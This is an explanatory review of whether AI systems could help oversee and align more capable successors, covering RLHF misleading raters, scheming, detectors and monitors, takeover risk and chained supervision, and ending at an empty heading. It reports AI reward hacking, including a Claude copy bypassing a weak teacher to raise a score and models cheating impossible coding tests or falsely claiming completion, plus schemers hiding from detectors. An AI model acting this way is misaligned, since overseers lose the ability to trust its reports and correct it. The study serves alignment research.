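# Whether AI systems that humans can still oversee could help align more capable ones

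## Why supervising more capable AI is a problem

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check it. It depends heavily on oversight, which means judging a system's behaviour or work well enough to correct, retrain or stop it. In the early years of language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents), people did the judging, and they were usually better than the system at the task. That is no longer reliably true. Many researchers, and some AI companies, therefore hope to use bootstrapping, in which humans oversee a system slightly more capable than they are, that system helps to oversee or align the next one, and so on. Researchers disagree about whether this can work, and much of the disagreement stems from a weakness in how models learn from human judgement.

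### Learning from human ratings

After learning to predict text, a language model can write fluently but does not readily follow instructions. To change that, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate samples of the model's output, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because collecting human ratings at every step of training would cost too much. Developers then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its outputs score well with the reward model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) describe RLHF as very effective when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad.

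*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a hurried human rater thinks it is, and what score the reward model gives it. Developers care about correctness and can measure human opinion at some expense, but training directly raises the reward model's score. If raters make a consistent mistake, such as overrating answers with an assertive tone, the reward model learns the same mistake, and training then favours outputs that exploit it. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers meant it to capture.

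Some reward hacking is crude. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), copies of the company's AI model, Claude, had to get a strong model to learn from a weaker "teacher" model. One copy found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to always give that answer. The researchers spotted this and disqualified the entry.

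Reward hacking that fools the raters themselves is more worrying. Wen and colleagues tested for it with two small models of about seven billion parameters each, neither of which they had asked to mislead anyone. They found that people checking code typically write two or three simple tests, so they imitated this in training by giving the programming model full reward for any program that passed the two simplest tests available. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then had ten minutes per program to judge whether it was correct, and could write and run their own tests. After the training, the model's programs were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, but they were barely more correct. The students approved them 14.3 percentage points more often, and the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On a reading task with two possible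 answers and three minutes per question, training with one of the reward models raised the evaluators' error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

These models are weak by current standards, and the time limit explains much of the result, since evaluators would presumably have caught more with more time. But real reviewers have time limits too, and extra checking does not always help. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people researched GPT-4's answers online before judging them and became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues describe a "dependency trap" behind such results, in which people most want AI's help where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, which is also where they are least able to check whether the help is good.

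The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that raters may also mark down correct answers they cannot follow. The same training that rewards plausible mistakes can therefore discourage a model's best work.

### A million lines of code

Burns and colleagues gave the hypothetical example of a model far more capable than its users that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run.

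By early 2026, a team at OpenAI that grew from three engineers to seven had built a software product of about a million lines in five months without writing any of it by hand (Lopopolo, 2026, *Harness engineering*). The company's coding agent, Codex, wrote the code, tests and documentation. Engineers could review proposed changes but did not have to, and the team moved almost all reviewing to other agents because human attention had become the scarce resource.

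Lopopolo says the product works. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used it, and agents fix it when it breaks. Daily use is a decent test of whether software does what its users want, but a much poorer way to find flaws that appear only in rare conditions or to check whether an agent has described its own code accurately.

The engineers could presumably have understood any particular file, but there was too much to read. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output becomes too advanced for experts to understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June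 2026) likewise reports that human code review has become a bottleneck inside the company.

A company with too much AI output to review can hire more reviewers, check a sample, or slow down. None of this helps when the work is too difficult for any available reviewer to follow, however long they have. Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions of scalable oversight, one for each problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Researchers now also use the term for methods that would let a weaker supervisor, human or AI, reliably judge a more capable system. How hard this is should depend on the capability gap, meaning how much more capable the system is than its supervisor. *Calibrating Conservatism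 for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that treats the probability of successful oversight as a function of that gap.

In January 2026, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that people could still read and understand what models produced. Much of current practice depends on this, including making training data and reading transcripts. Once people can no longer follow what models do on many tasks, Leike expects alignment work to feel more like raising the score on a test that researchers cannot inspect and only partly trust.

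The problems described so far can arise even if a model has no aims of its own. Oversight becomes harder still if a system is scheming, which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The paper distinguishes scheming from isolated misbehaviour such as reward hacking. Close inspection can expose a reward hack, but a scheming system would behave well wherever it expected close inspection. Reports from everyday use look more like ordinary misbehaviour than scheming. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, models oversell their work and say they have finished tasks when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program cannot easily check.

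### Producing an answer and judging one

There is some hope of supervising a more capable system because judging an answer often takes less skill than producing it. A proof that took years to find may take a day to check, and someone who could never write a sorting program can see whether its output is in order. Researchers call producing an answer generation and judging it evaluation. Burns and colleagues note that scalable oversight methods typically exploit cases where evaluation is easier than generation, or where a hard problem splits into simpler ones.

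Alignment research is not always easier to evaluate than to produce. It may well be harder to establish that a model is honest, and has not just learned to pass the honesty tests, than to devise a training method meant to make it honest. AI agents can already propose and run many experiments cheaply. After watching nine copies of Claude do so, Anthropic suggested that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from coming up with ideas to making sure the experiments can be trusted.

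The difficulty of supervising a more capable AI depends largely on whether the task is crisp, meaning that it has a clear test of success. Experts may disagree about the result of a fuzzy task, which has no such test. Anthropic gave its nine agents the crisp task of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels and bringing it as close as they could to the best score it was capable of. A server returned the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one and 1 if it reaches its best score. Anyone can compare two PGR scores, but the trick with the most common answer shows that a clear test can still be open to cheating.

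One fuzzy task, which Bowkis and colleagues use as an example, is interpreting results from a "model organism", a model to which researchers have deliberately given some flaw, such as a hidden goal. If researchers find a technique that detects the flaw, they must judge how much this reveals about whether the next, more capable model is scheming. That depends on how closely the artificial case resembles a natural one, and competent people will weigh the resemblance differently. Somebody still has to make the judgement, because a safety assessment, an overall estimate of how likely the next model is to be safe, draws on many like it.

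Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues observe that people struggle to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet easily recognise one. They are concerned with a narrower group of tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) divides research more finely, by how people evaluate it. The first kind is "number-go-up" work, such as raising a PGR score. The second is ordinary experimental science, which includes a lot of alignment research and which Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record of evaluating. The third is conceptual work, which people can check only by thinking about it. This division seems more accurate than a simple split between crisp and fuzzy tasks, because many alignment experiments fall between the two.

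Still, alignment has a disproportionate number of fuzzy tasks because it is dangerous to test directly. Developers who want a more capable model can train one, run a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. The equivalent test of alignment would be to give a powerful system a chance to do serious harm and see whether it did. Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". Researchers have to rely on indirect measures, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply.

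### When a mistake cannot be undone

Most failures of oversight are recoverable. If a reviewer misses a bug, for example, users complain and somebody fixes it. But recovery requires people to notice the mistake while they can still act on it, and with a very capable system they might not.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing the power to decide its own future. Bad oversight could lead to either outcome in a few steps. Developers train a system whose aims differ from what they intended. Their checks miss the difference, or the system conceals it. They then deploy the system with so much capability and access that, by the time its behaviour reveals the problem, nobody can correct it or switch it off. Even without hidden aims, a large enough error in a system that nobody can stop would have the same result. Bowkis and colleagues point out that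 science usually corrects its errors through repeated trial, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. Anthropic describes a more gradual version, in which today's rare misalignments compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. How likely this is depends on how capable the systems become and how much freedom people give them.

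### Extending the chain, or making it unnecessary

Talk of bootstrapping tends to run together two questions that have different answers and call for different evidence.

One question is whether a chain of supervisors can extend to very capable systems. In the chain that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, human researchers and many copies of Agent N gather evidence about Agent N+1. If the evidence indicates a low enough risk that Agent N+1 is scheming, the developer deploys it, and it joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. The procedure requires that Agent 0 is not scheming, and its proponents hope that each capability gap stays small enough for the current agents to handle. The procedure has to work at every step for as long as developers keep building more capable systems.

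The other question is whether AI labour can discover an alignment method that works at any level of capability, even when a supervisor can't follow what the system does. Such a method would no longer need the chain. Leike's version of the goal is deliberately modest. People need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are, by themselves. Oversight then has to work up to roughly human level, where Leike expects people to understand what an automated researcher is doing because alignment research is their own field.

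A chain of supervision and the discovery of a general alignment method could each succeed without the other. The chain might break at a level far above human ability, after systems lower down had already found a general method. Or it might hold at every step so far without producing one, so developers would have to repeat the process with each new model. Evidence that a weak model can supervise a strong one is relevant to the chain, and evidence that AI agents can invent better training methods is relevant to discovery. Anthropic's experiment is easy to misread because it involved both, with agents doing alignment research on the problem of weak supervision.

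A human or an AI would still have to judge whether a newly discovered alignment method will work on systems more capable than any yet built. Testing the method on such a system would mean taking the risk that the method is supposed to remove.

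## The argument for extending oversight step by step

The idea of a chain of overseers predates modern chatbots. It began as a way to strengthen a weak overseer by giving it time and help. Over about ten years, it grew into a plan for automating alignment research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each taken up some form of that plan.

### A weak overseer with plenty of time

In December 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was working on approval-directed agents, AI systems that take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly. Such an agent works best with a very smart overseer, which is hard to find once the agent is smarter than people. Christiano proposed building up the overseer gradually. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee one slightly smarter than itself. The smarter agent can then do the same for one smarter still, and this can continue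 until the agents' abilities are limited by the technology rather than by the overseer's judgment.

In Christiano's example, a human, Hugh, oversees an AI assistant, Arthur. To rate one of Arthur's proposed actions, Hugh can consult another copy of Arthur, whose advice he also rates, again with Arthur's help. This regress doesn't have to be carried out in full, because developers can have Hugh rate a sample of Arthur's proposals and train a model to predict how he would rate the rest. Arthur's advice is not very useful at first, but it improves as the ratings accumulate. With Arthur's help, Hugh becomes a better judge than he was alone, and Arthur then learns from his better ratings. Christiano's later proposal, ALBA (2016), split the process into generations, with copies of one trained agent working together to oversee the training of the next. ALBA was a forerunner of iterated amplification,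 which builds a training signal for hard questions out of answers to easier ones.

The argument depends on overseers being able to make up for less skill with more time, which works better for some tasks than others. Someone slow at arithmetic can still check a long calculation line by line, but a poor Go player will not understand a champion's best move even after studying it for a week.

### A research assistant that is good enough

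In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, shifted the emphasis from judging to research. He thought people might not be able to solve alignment completely by themselves, so he suggested they aim for a "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. This would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones.

Leike argued that such a system need not be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work much faster and try many things in parallel. He also assumed that ideas are easier to judge than to invent. If researchers can recognise a promising idea, they can ask a model for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best. He said that alignment research was short of people, and that automation would let organisations turn computing power into progress. In his view, the system would not need to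 be fully aligned or have internet access, as long as it was sometimes helpful.

Leike pointed out that if people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they would also struggle to recognise one from a human colleague, so doing the research by hand would not avoid the problem. That seems right, but a colleague offers only a handful of proposals. When a judge picks the best-looking of a million, the winner may look best because of a flaw that the judge cannot see, much as RLHF can reward plausible mistakes.

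Leike acknowledged that a system able to help with alignment would be very close to one that speeds up AI progress in general, because the daily work of alignment research is so similar to that of other machine learning research. He expected AI to automate machine learning research anyway, in which case building an alignment assistant would not change the overall pace much.

### What became of Superalignment

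OpenAI adopted Leike's idea as a company programme in July 2023, announcing it in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and gave them four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarises the plan more bluntly as having the automated researcher "solve the rest of the problem".

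Most of the plan therefore concerned the first automated researcher. To train it, the team would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and study how models extend what they have learned to tasks that nobody can supervise. To check the result, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internal workings. It would then test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods detected the worst of them. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted that other assumptions could also fail, including the assumption that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training.

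OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, based on half a dozen sources, that the team never received close to that share. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% of the total each year or only 5%. When Leike left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, replied that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn understood them to favour testing the models under development over theoretical work on future ones.

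The team never got to try bootstrapping at the planned scale, so the episode is weak evidence about whether bootstrapping works. It is better evidence about whether a company will keep supporting alignment research when its products need the same chips.

### Google DeepMind's plan and the positions in 2026

Google DeepMind's version is more cautious about automation. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe automation as a way to accelerate alignment research, not as the main aim. Their plan covers systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves superintelligence for later. But they think automated researchers will probably make human ones obsolete before anyone builds a superintelligence. Once that happens, they expect to depend on bootstrapping, in which aligned AI systems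 design their successors and align them better than people could.

Shah and colleagues also propose a more immediate use, in which the previous generation of AI acts as the judge when developers align a new one. The judge might collude with the new system, but they point out that it would then have to overlook a particular kind of bad behaviour almost every time, because flagging even half the cases would probably be enough to train the behaviour away or expose it. Developers can therefore test whether the judge reports artificial examples of bad behaviour, provided it cannot tell them from real ones.

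The plan's first line of defence is to train the model to be aligned, and its second is to limit the harm a misaligned model can do, through monitoring and restricted access. Shah and colleagues say that only alignment makes bootstrapping possible, because an aligned model will "try its best" to align the next one. Security measures might stop a misaligned model from doing serious damage, but they cannot make it work hard at a research problem, and sabotage is difficult to spot in novel research.

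According to Fortune (2026), Google DeepMind still treats alignment as a key component of safety, but it now accepts that nobody may ever fully solve it, and has designed layers of security in case its own AI agents act like rogue insiders. These layers are a sensible precaution against harm, but by the reasoning of Shah and colleagues, they cannot replace alignment if those agents are also supposed to align their successors.

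In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that automating alignment research was becoming more important as AI begins to build itself, so that safety research can keep pace. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as writing that each version of Claude could build the next "without human involvement". This would be full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable models that then do the same. In December 2025 OpenAI called this process potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

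The case for bootstrapping has changed. In 2022 Leike mainly worried that alignment might be too hard for people to solve unaided. By 2026 the companies were at least as worried that people would be too slow. Clark's scenario also illustrates that having each model build the next is easier than having each model oversee the next, since a model can build its successor without anybody having checked either.

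### The argument as an induction

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, are sceptical of the plan but describe it more precisely than most of its supporters do. Their chain starts with an Agent 0 that is not scheming. At each step, people and copies of Agent N must both find a way to align Agent N+1 and assess its safety by estimating the probability that it is not scheming. Each agent that passes helps to assess the next. People delegate more of the research at every stage, and hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at all the relevant tasks.

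The argument for such a chain has the form of a proof by induction. If a statement is true of 0, and its truth for any whole number N guarantees its truth for N+1, then it is true of every whole number. Unlike a mathematical proof, however, a safety assessment can establish only that a step will probably succeed. If each step has a 99% chance of succeeding, given that all the earlier ones did, then a chain of 20 steps has about an 82% chance and a chain of 50 about 60%.

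A second difficulty is that people must be able to check each agent's research, as well as trust that the agent isn't scheming. An agent with no hidden objective might still produce research that nobody can assess, which would leave people unable to judge the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues write in a footnote that if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, its safety assessment must also estimate how likely it is that others can check that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

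The paper describes three ways the chain could break. A scheming agent could sabotage the research. The researchers could fail to find a way to align Agent N+1 and know they had failed. Or they could wrongly believe they had succeeded, and most of the paper is about this possibility.

### Six premises

The inductive argument holds only if the first agent is trustworthy, the steps are small, AI becomes helpful before it becomes dangerous, errors do not accumulate, there is enough time for each step, and developers can stop.

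The premise that Agent 0 is trustworthy is probably the easiest of these to defend today. Bowkis and colleagues note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. The premise would be false if a model were already scheming well enough to hide it, or if Agent 0 had no hidden aims but did careless alignment work and oversold it. For this reason, some critics think the plan does things in the wrong order. Leahy and colleagues (2024), quoted by Carlsmith, call it an "ordering error" to use AI for alignment before solving alignment. Supporters can answer that Agent 0 need not be perfectly aligned, since people can still check much of what it does. But some of the present confidence in AI models rests on their being too weak to cause a catastrophe even if they tried. That does not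 apply to later agents, whose good behaviour will depend on what they are trying to do.

Developers can partly control the size of each step by training and studying intermediate models before a much larger one. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. In the studies they review, researchers could predict average scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points when training compute rose tenfold. Individual skills are less predictable. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went straight from guessing to above 90% on a task, such as GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems, and two of these involved roughly ten times more training compute. Their approach can tolerate sudden gains that are not too large, too frequent or too general.

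The chain works only if the gap between what each agent does and what the previous one can check is small, and smooth benchmark scores do not quite establish this. A model that learns to recognise when someone is testing it may score about the same as its predecessor on everything else, but the old tests would no longer be good evidence about it, so the gap in oversight would be large.

AI must also become helpful before it becomes too dangerous to use. Carlsmith calls the period between these points a "sweet spot", when AI systems can radically improve safety work but people's precautions leave them no real option of taking power from humanity. Better precautions, such as stronger computer security, would lengthen this period, and AI could help build them. But the sweet spot might not exist if the skills needed for first-rate alignment research are also enough to defeat the precautions.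 It might also pass too quickly to be useful, or people might be unable to get good work out of systems that are capable of it. After the sweet spot, people would be relying on AI systems to choose not to take power, which Carlsmith considers much scarier but still workable if alignment has advanced far enough by then.

Whether errors accumulate depends on how much of one agent's misalignment passes to the next. Suppose, as a simplification, that each agent passes on a fraction *k* of its own error, and that each round of training adds a new error of size *d*. If *k* is less than 1, the total error settles at *d*/(1 − *k*), which is 2*d* when each agent passes on half its error. If *k* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing. Sceptics who expect each model to be at best as well aligned as the one that trained it are in effect assuming that *k* is at least 1. One reason to expect a lower *k*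 is that a more capable overseer can find more of the situations in which its successor would misbehave, and developers can then train the successor on them. However, an overseer built in much the same way as its successor may share its blind spots. A scheming overseer is a separate problem, because it might deliberately preserve its own aims in the next model.

The time available for each step depends on how much AI research speeds up when AI systems do it. Shah and colleagues borrow a model from growth economics, in which *A* is the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A* raised to the power 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much additional research effort speeds up progress, and β how quickly further improvements get harder to find. When λ is greater than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the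 one before, and the time available to assess each new agent is likely to shrink too. Shah and colleagues cite Erdil and colleagues (2024), who estimated the ratio λ/β at 0.83 for computer chess, which has the best data, and typically at a little over 1 for other kinds of software, though not by a statistically significant margin. The model overestimates growth by ignoring the computing power that experiments need, and underestimates it by ignoring any increase in the number of chips.

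Rapid progress would matter less if alignment research accelerated equally. Shah and colleagues expect this for the near future, since capabilities and alignment research both involve tasks that AI is learning to do, such as running experiments and creating datasets. Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops, one in which AI labour makes AI more capable and one in which it makes more capable AI safe to use. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or hold it back. The safety loop would fall behind if its slowest parts could not be sped up, for example if people had to watch a model in use for months to learn how it behaves, or if every assessment required a few human experts to debate ambiguous evidence.

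Holding capabilities back requires developers to be able to stop. If researchers find no way to align Agent N+1, the developer has to keep it out of service, however useful it would be, though Agent N can still work on the problem. Carlsmith argues that if only a limited delay is possible, the sweet spot is a good time for it, because AI systems can then put the extra time to use. He accepts that people will be sceptical of a plan to advance quickly towards danger and stop at the last moment. Competition makes stopping harder, and Shah and colleagues warn that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a less careful one races ahead. The premise that developers can stop would look stronger if the leading companies had agreed in advance which results would make them stop and had given outsiders the means to check. Kahn's reporting on Superalignment counts against it, because withholding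 a finished model would cost a company far more than handing over some promised chips.

### What a chain needs and what a discovery needs

These premises describe a chain that goes on indefinitely. Discovering a general alignment method makes different demands.

A chain requires many fairly modest judgements. At each step, people and Agent N have to judge one system that is only somewhat more capable than Agent N. They can run it with safeguards, compare it with earlier models and learn from what went wrong last time. But they have to be right about every agent they deploy. Each agent helps to evaluate the next, so a mistake at one step can corrupt all the later ones.

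Researchers seeking a discovery can fail many times, provided that they recognise the failures, and they need to accept a correct method only once. That judgement is much harder, though, because it covers systems far more capable than any they have tested. OpenAI set a high standard in 2023, when it wrote that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved.

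Producing ideas in bulk makes this worse. Suppose AI agents propose a million alignment methods, of which ten would work. If reviewers accept all ten and wrongly accept only one in a thousand of the others, they accept about a thousand bad methods, and each accepted method has roughly a 1% chance of working. For an accepted method to have even odds of working, they would have to reject 99,999 of every 100,000 bad methods. A proof would make a method easier to trust, but only as far as the proof's assumptions match the real system.

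In practice, the chain and the discovery of a general method depend on each other. The chain would need to hold only until some generation of agents found such a method and helped people check it, and that generation might not have to be far above human level. Shah and colleagues think that overseers have enough advantages to supervise a moderately stronger system, even if the same techniques would fail with a superintelligence. The chain would also supply reviewers whom people have some reason to trust. Developers would not have to rely only on their first judgement of the method. If it is supposed to work at any level of capability, they can test it again on each new model while they can still check the results independently, and go back to the previous model if it fails.

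## Arguments that the steps will fail, and the replies

### Selecting for work that people cannot judge

Developers usually get good work out of a machine learning system by rewarding work that passes some check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that alignment research has no adequate check. If people cannot tell good alignment work from bad, rewarding what they approve of encourages reward hacking, in which a system learns to win approval without doing good work. More capable systems will be better at this.

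Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2025 with a foundation that expects human-level AI in about 2050, mainly out of social conformity. The foundation runs an essay contest on what it might be getting wrong, and its judges give the prize to someone who reassures them that AI is even less of a risk than they thought. If the foundation then wants to train an AI to tell it the truth about its forecast, it can use only its own writing and its judges' verdicts, and both would teach the AI to agree with the foundation.

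Alignment researchers have trouble settling their disagreements. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano and could not work out who was right, even though both men were honest. AI systems would be harder to judge because they might be lying.

Yudkowsky was replying to Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher who had argued that people should aim for deference, which means letting AI systems do nearly all the work of aligning their successors and make the related strategic decisions. Clymer said the agents must first be more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable at everything the job involves. To test capability, developers could remove a year of AI safety research from a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers it. He expected trustworthiness to be harder to establish.

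Yudkowsky asked what simple principle would let people who can't judge alignment arguments trust an AI's. Clymer answered with a chain of emulated researchers. Developers first train an AI to imitate a top researcher (his example was Yudkowsky) working for three months. Copies of that AI then build and check one that imitates six months of the researcher's work, which builds one for a year, and so on. Twelve doublings would turn three months of work into about a thousand years. Each emulation only has to judge a successor whose task is twice as long as its own, so nobody has to judge all thousand years at once.

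Clymer argued that a system that behaves well on a three-month project is unlikely to behave very differently on a six-month one, unless it was faking good behavior. He also argued that small errors need not build up, because faithful copies of careful researchers would look for and correct them. This assumes that *k*, the fraction of its error that each agent passes on, is less than 1. Clymer said he did not know whether this would hold in practice.

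Yudkowsky thought the first step would fail. He argued that any system trained to imitate him successfully would become dangerous, because it would be past the point where a mind "starts reflecting on itself and pulling itself together". Clymer said he would not be surprised if this happened by default, and that preventing it in the earliest emulations was most of the work humans still had to do. Humans would therefore still need to judge whether a particular system is faking, instead of whether an alignment argument is right. Clymer thinks researchers can study whether a system is faking by experiment.

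Other participants doubted that experiments would help much. If researchers detect a scheming thought and train the model not to have it, they may only teach the model to hide it, and they would struggle to tell the difference. One answer is never to train on the detector. Researchers instead discard any model it flags, train another by a different method, and check again. Suppose one method in ten produces an honest model, and the detector passes every honest model but misses a tenth of the schemers. Out of 100 models, ten honest ones and nine schemers would pass, so slightly more than half of those that pass would be honest. Trying more methods doesn't change this proportion, as long as the researchers don't use the detector's results to choose the next method. If they do, they are gradually training against the detector. Discarding flagged models is clearly better than training on the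 detector, but slightly better than even odds of honesty are a poor basis for handing over alignment research.

The emulation chain has another weakness, unrelated to honesty. Several researchers with three months each can't always do the work of one researcher with six, because some reasoning has to happen in order and people lose information when they hand work over. Carlsmith mentions a 2020 experiment by the research organisation Ought, in which dividing up a coding task was less efficient than having one person do it. Clymer replied that his chain was only an illustration. He expected developers to train agents mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then give them some further training on work that is harder to judge.

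That raises Yudkowsky's question again, because skill at checkable tasks might not carry over to alignment arguments. Clymer's answer was to train agents to imitate how people improve their opinions, rather than the opinions themselves. The foundation in Yudkowsky's example could check whether its AI responds to new evidence as a very reasonable person would, even if the AI ends up disagreeing about 2050. This is better than rewarding agreement, but judges who give prizes for reassurance may also think it reasonable to discount alarming evidence.

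*Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us* replies differently, arguing that institutions that cannot check human safety work, even with plenty of time, would also fail to solve the problem during a long pause in AI development. This weakens the case for a pause, the main alternative to bootstrapping. But people have an advantage in judging one another's work because, as Carlsmith points out, they often have good evidence that a colleague is at least trying to do good research.

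### Mistakes without bad intentions

Even a reliable test for faking would not be enough. Another participant in the discussion of Clymer's proposal imagined putting a kind musician in charge of difficult decisions about the economy. The musician might do a lot of damage despite being sincerely kind, because the job takes skills that a kind person can easily lack. Clymer agreed that developers would have to show separately that the agents have the skills they need.

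Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing alignment research are not scheming, and argue that the research could still convince people that a dangerous successor is safe. People make systematic errors in the fuzzy judgements that a safety assessment needs, and agents trained on human judgements will learn those errors.

Human scientists have the same weakness. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, and abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. But Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

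AI agents may also make mistakes that human researchers are unlikely to make, so reviewers are unlikely to look for them. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the purpose of the experiment to the model being tested. Models can also recognise the author of a text from subtle clues, which could give the test away in ways no reviewer would think to check.

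People are less likely to review research carefully when agents produce so much of it. Clymer imagined agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, which is about twenty years of full-time work for one person. Someone who still had to approve the results would just rubber-stamp them. People might also be unable to evaluate some of the work, however long they had, because it relies on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns learned from enormous amounts of data. If agents start to invent the measures of alignment as well as improve scores on them, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later research that uses it.

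Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models behave worse on harder tasks. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures support the claim that training rewards the appearance of success. They are weaker evidence about hidden errors, because the developers caught this behavior.

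The remaining reason is that AI research results are likely to be correlated, so if one is wrong, others are more likely to be wrong too. Copies of one model share their training and blind spots, their human reviewers share biases, and a whole field may rely on the same assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Every paper might be sound given the theory, and the overall assessment based on them could still be far too confident.

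Passing many tests can be much weaker evidence that a model is safe if the tests share a flaw. Suppose that a new model is equally likely to be scheming or not, that a non-scheming model always passes a certain kind of test, and that a scheming one passes half the time. Passing one test raises the odds that the model is not scheming from even to 2 to 1. If ten tests are independent, a scheming model has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, so passing all ten raises the odds to 1,024 to 1. But if the tests share a flaw that means any scheming model that passes one passes them all, the other nine results add no evidence. The odds stay at 2 to 1, which leaves a one in three chance that the model is scheming.

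Real tests probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that the ten tests are independent, but think there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw that lets every scheming model through. A scheming model then passes all ten slightly more than 10% of the time, so passing gives odds of about 10 to 1 that a model is safe. Thousands more tests of the same kind would barely improve these odds, because the 10% chance of a shared flaw would remain. Replacing five of the ten with tests of another kind, which has its own separate 10% chance of such a flaw, would raise the odds to about 61 to 1.

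So a developer gains much more from methods that would fail for different reasons than from a lot of research using one method. But it is hard to know whether the reasons really are different. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a group of papers can depend on one another even if every pair is independent, and that the pattern of dependence can change suddenly. If the next agent learns to interfere with its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't fails at once. Asking an agent to pick a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

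Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, but they would need a way to check that it had. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, as many scalable oversight methods do. Some of the smaller judgements would still be hard, though, and existing methods have no good way to recombine probabilities that depend on one another. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a judge and break a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, but a safety assessment requires weighing uncertain evidence.

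Researchers can at least measure parts of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with help from AI agents. This would show which planted errors people miss, but not whether an AI's own errors resemble them. They also suggest using tasks that experts can judge and novices can't, to test whether a method brings the novices closer to the right answer. If AI mistakes are unlike human ones, human and AI reviewers together might catch more than either would alone, as long as the AI reviewers' training differs enough from that of the agents whose work they check.

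### Feedback and second chances

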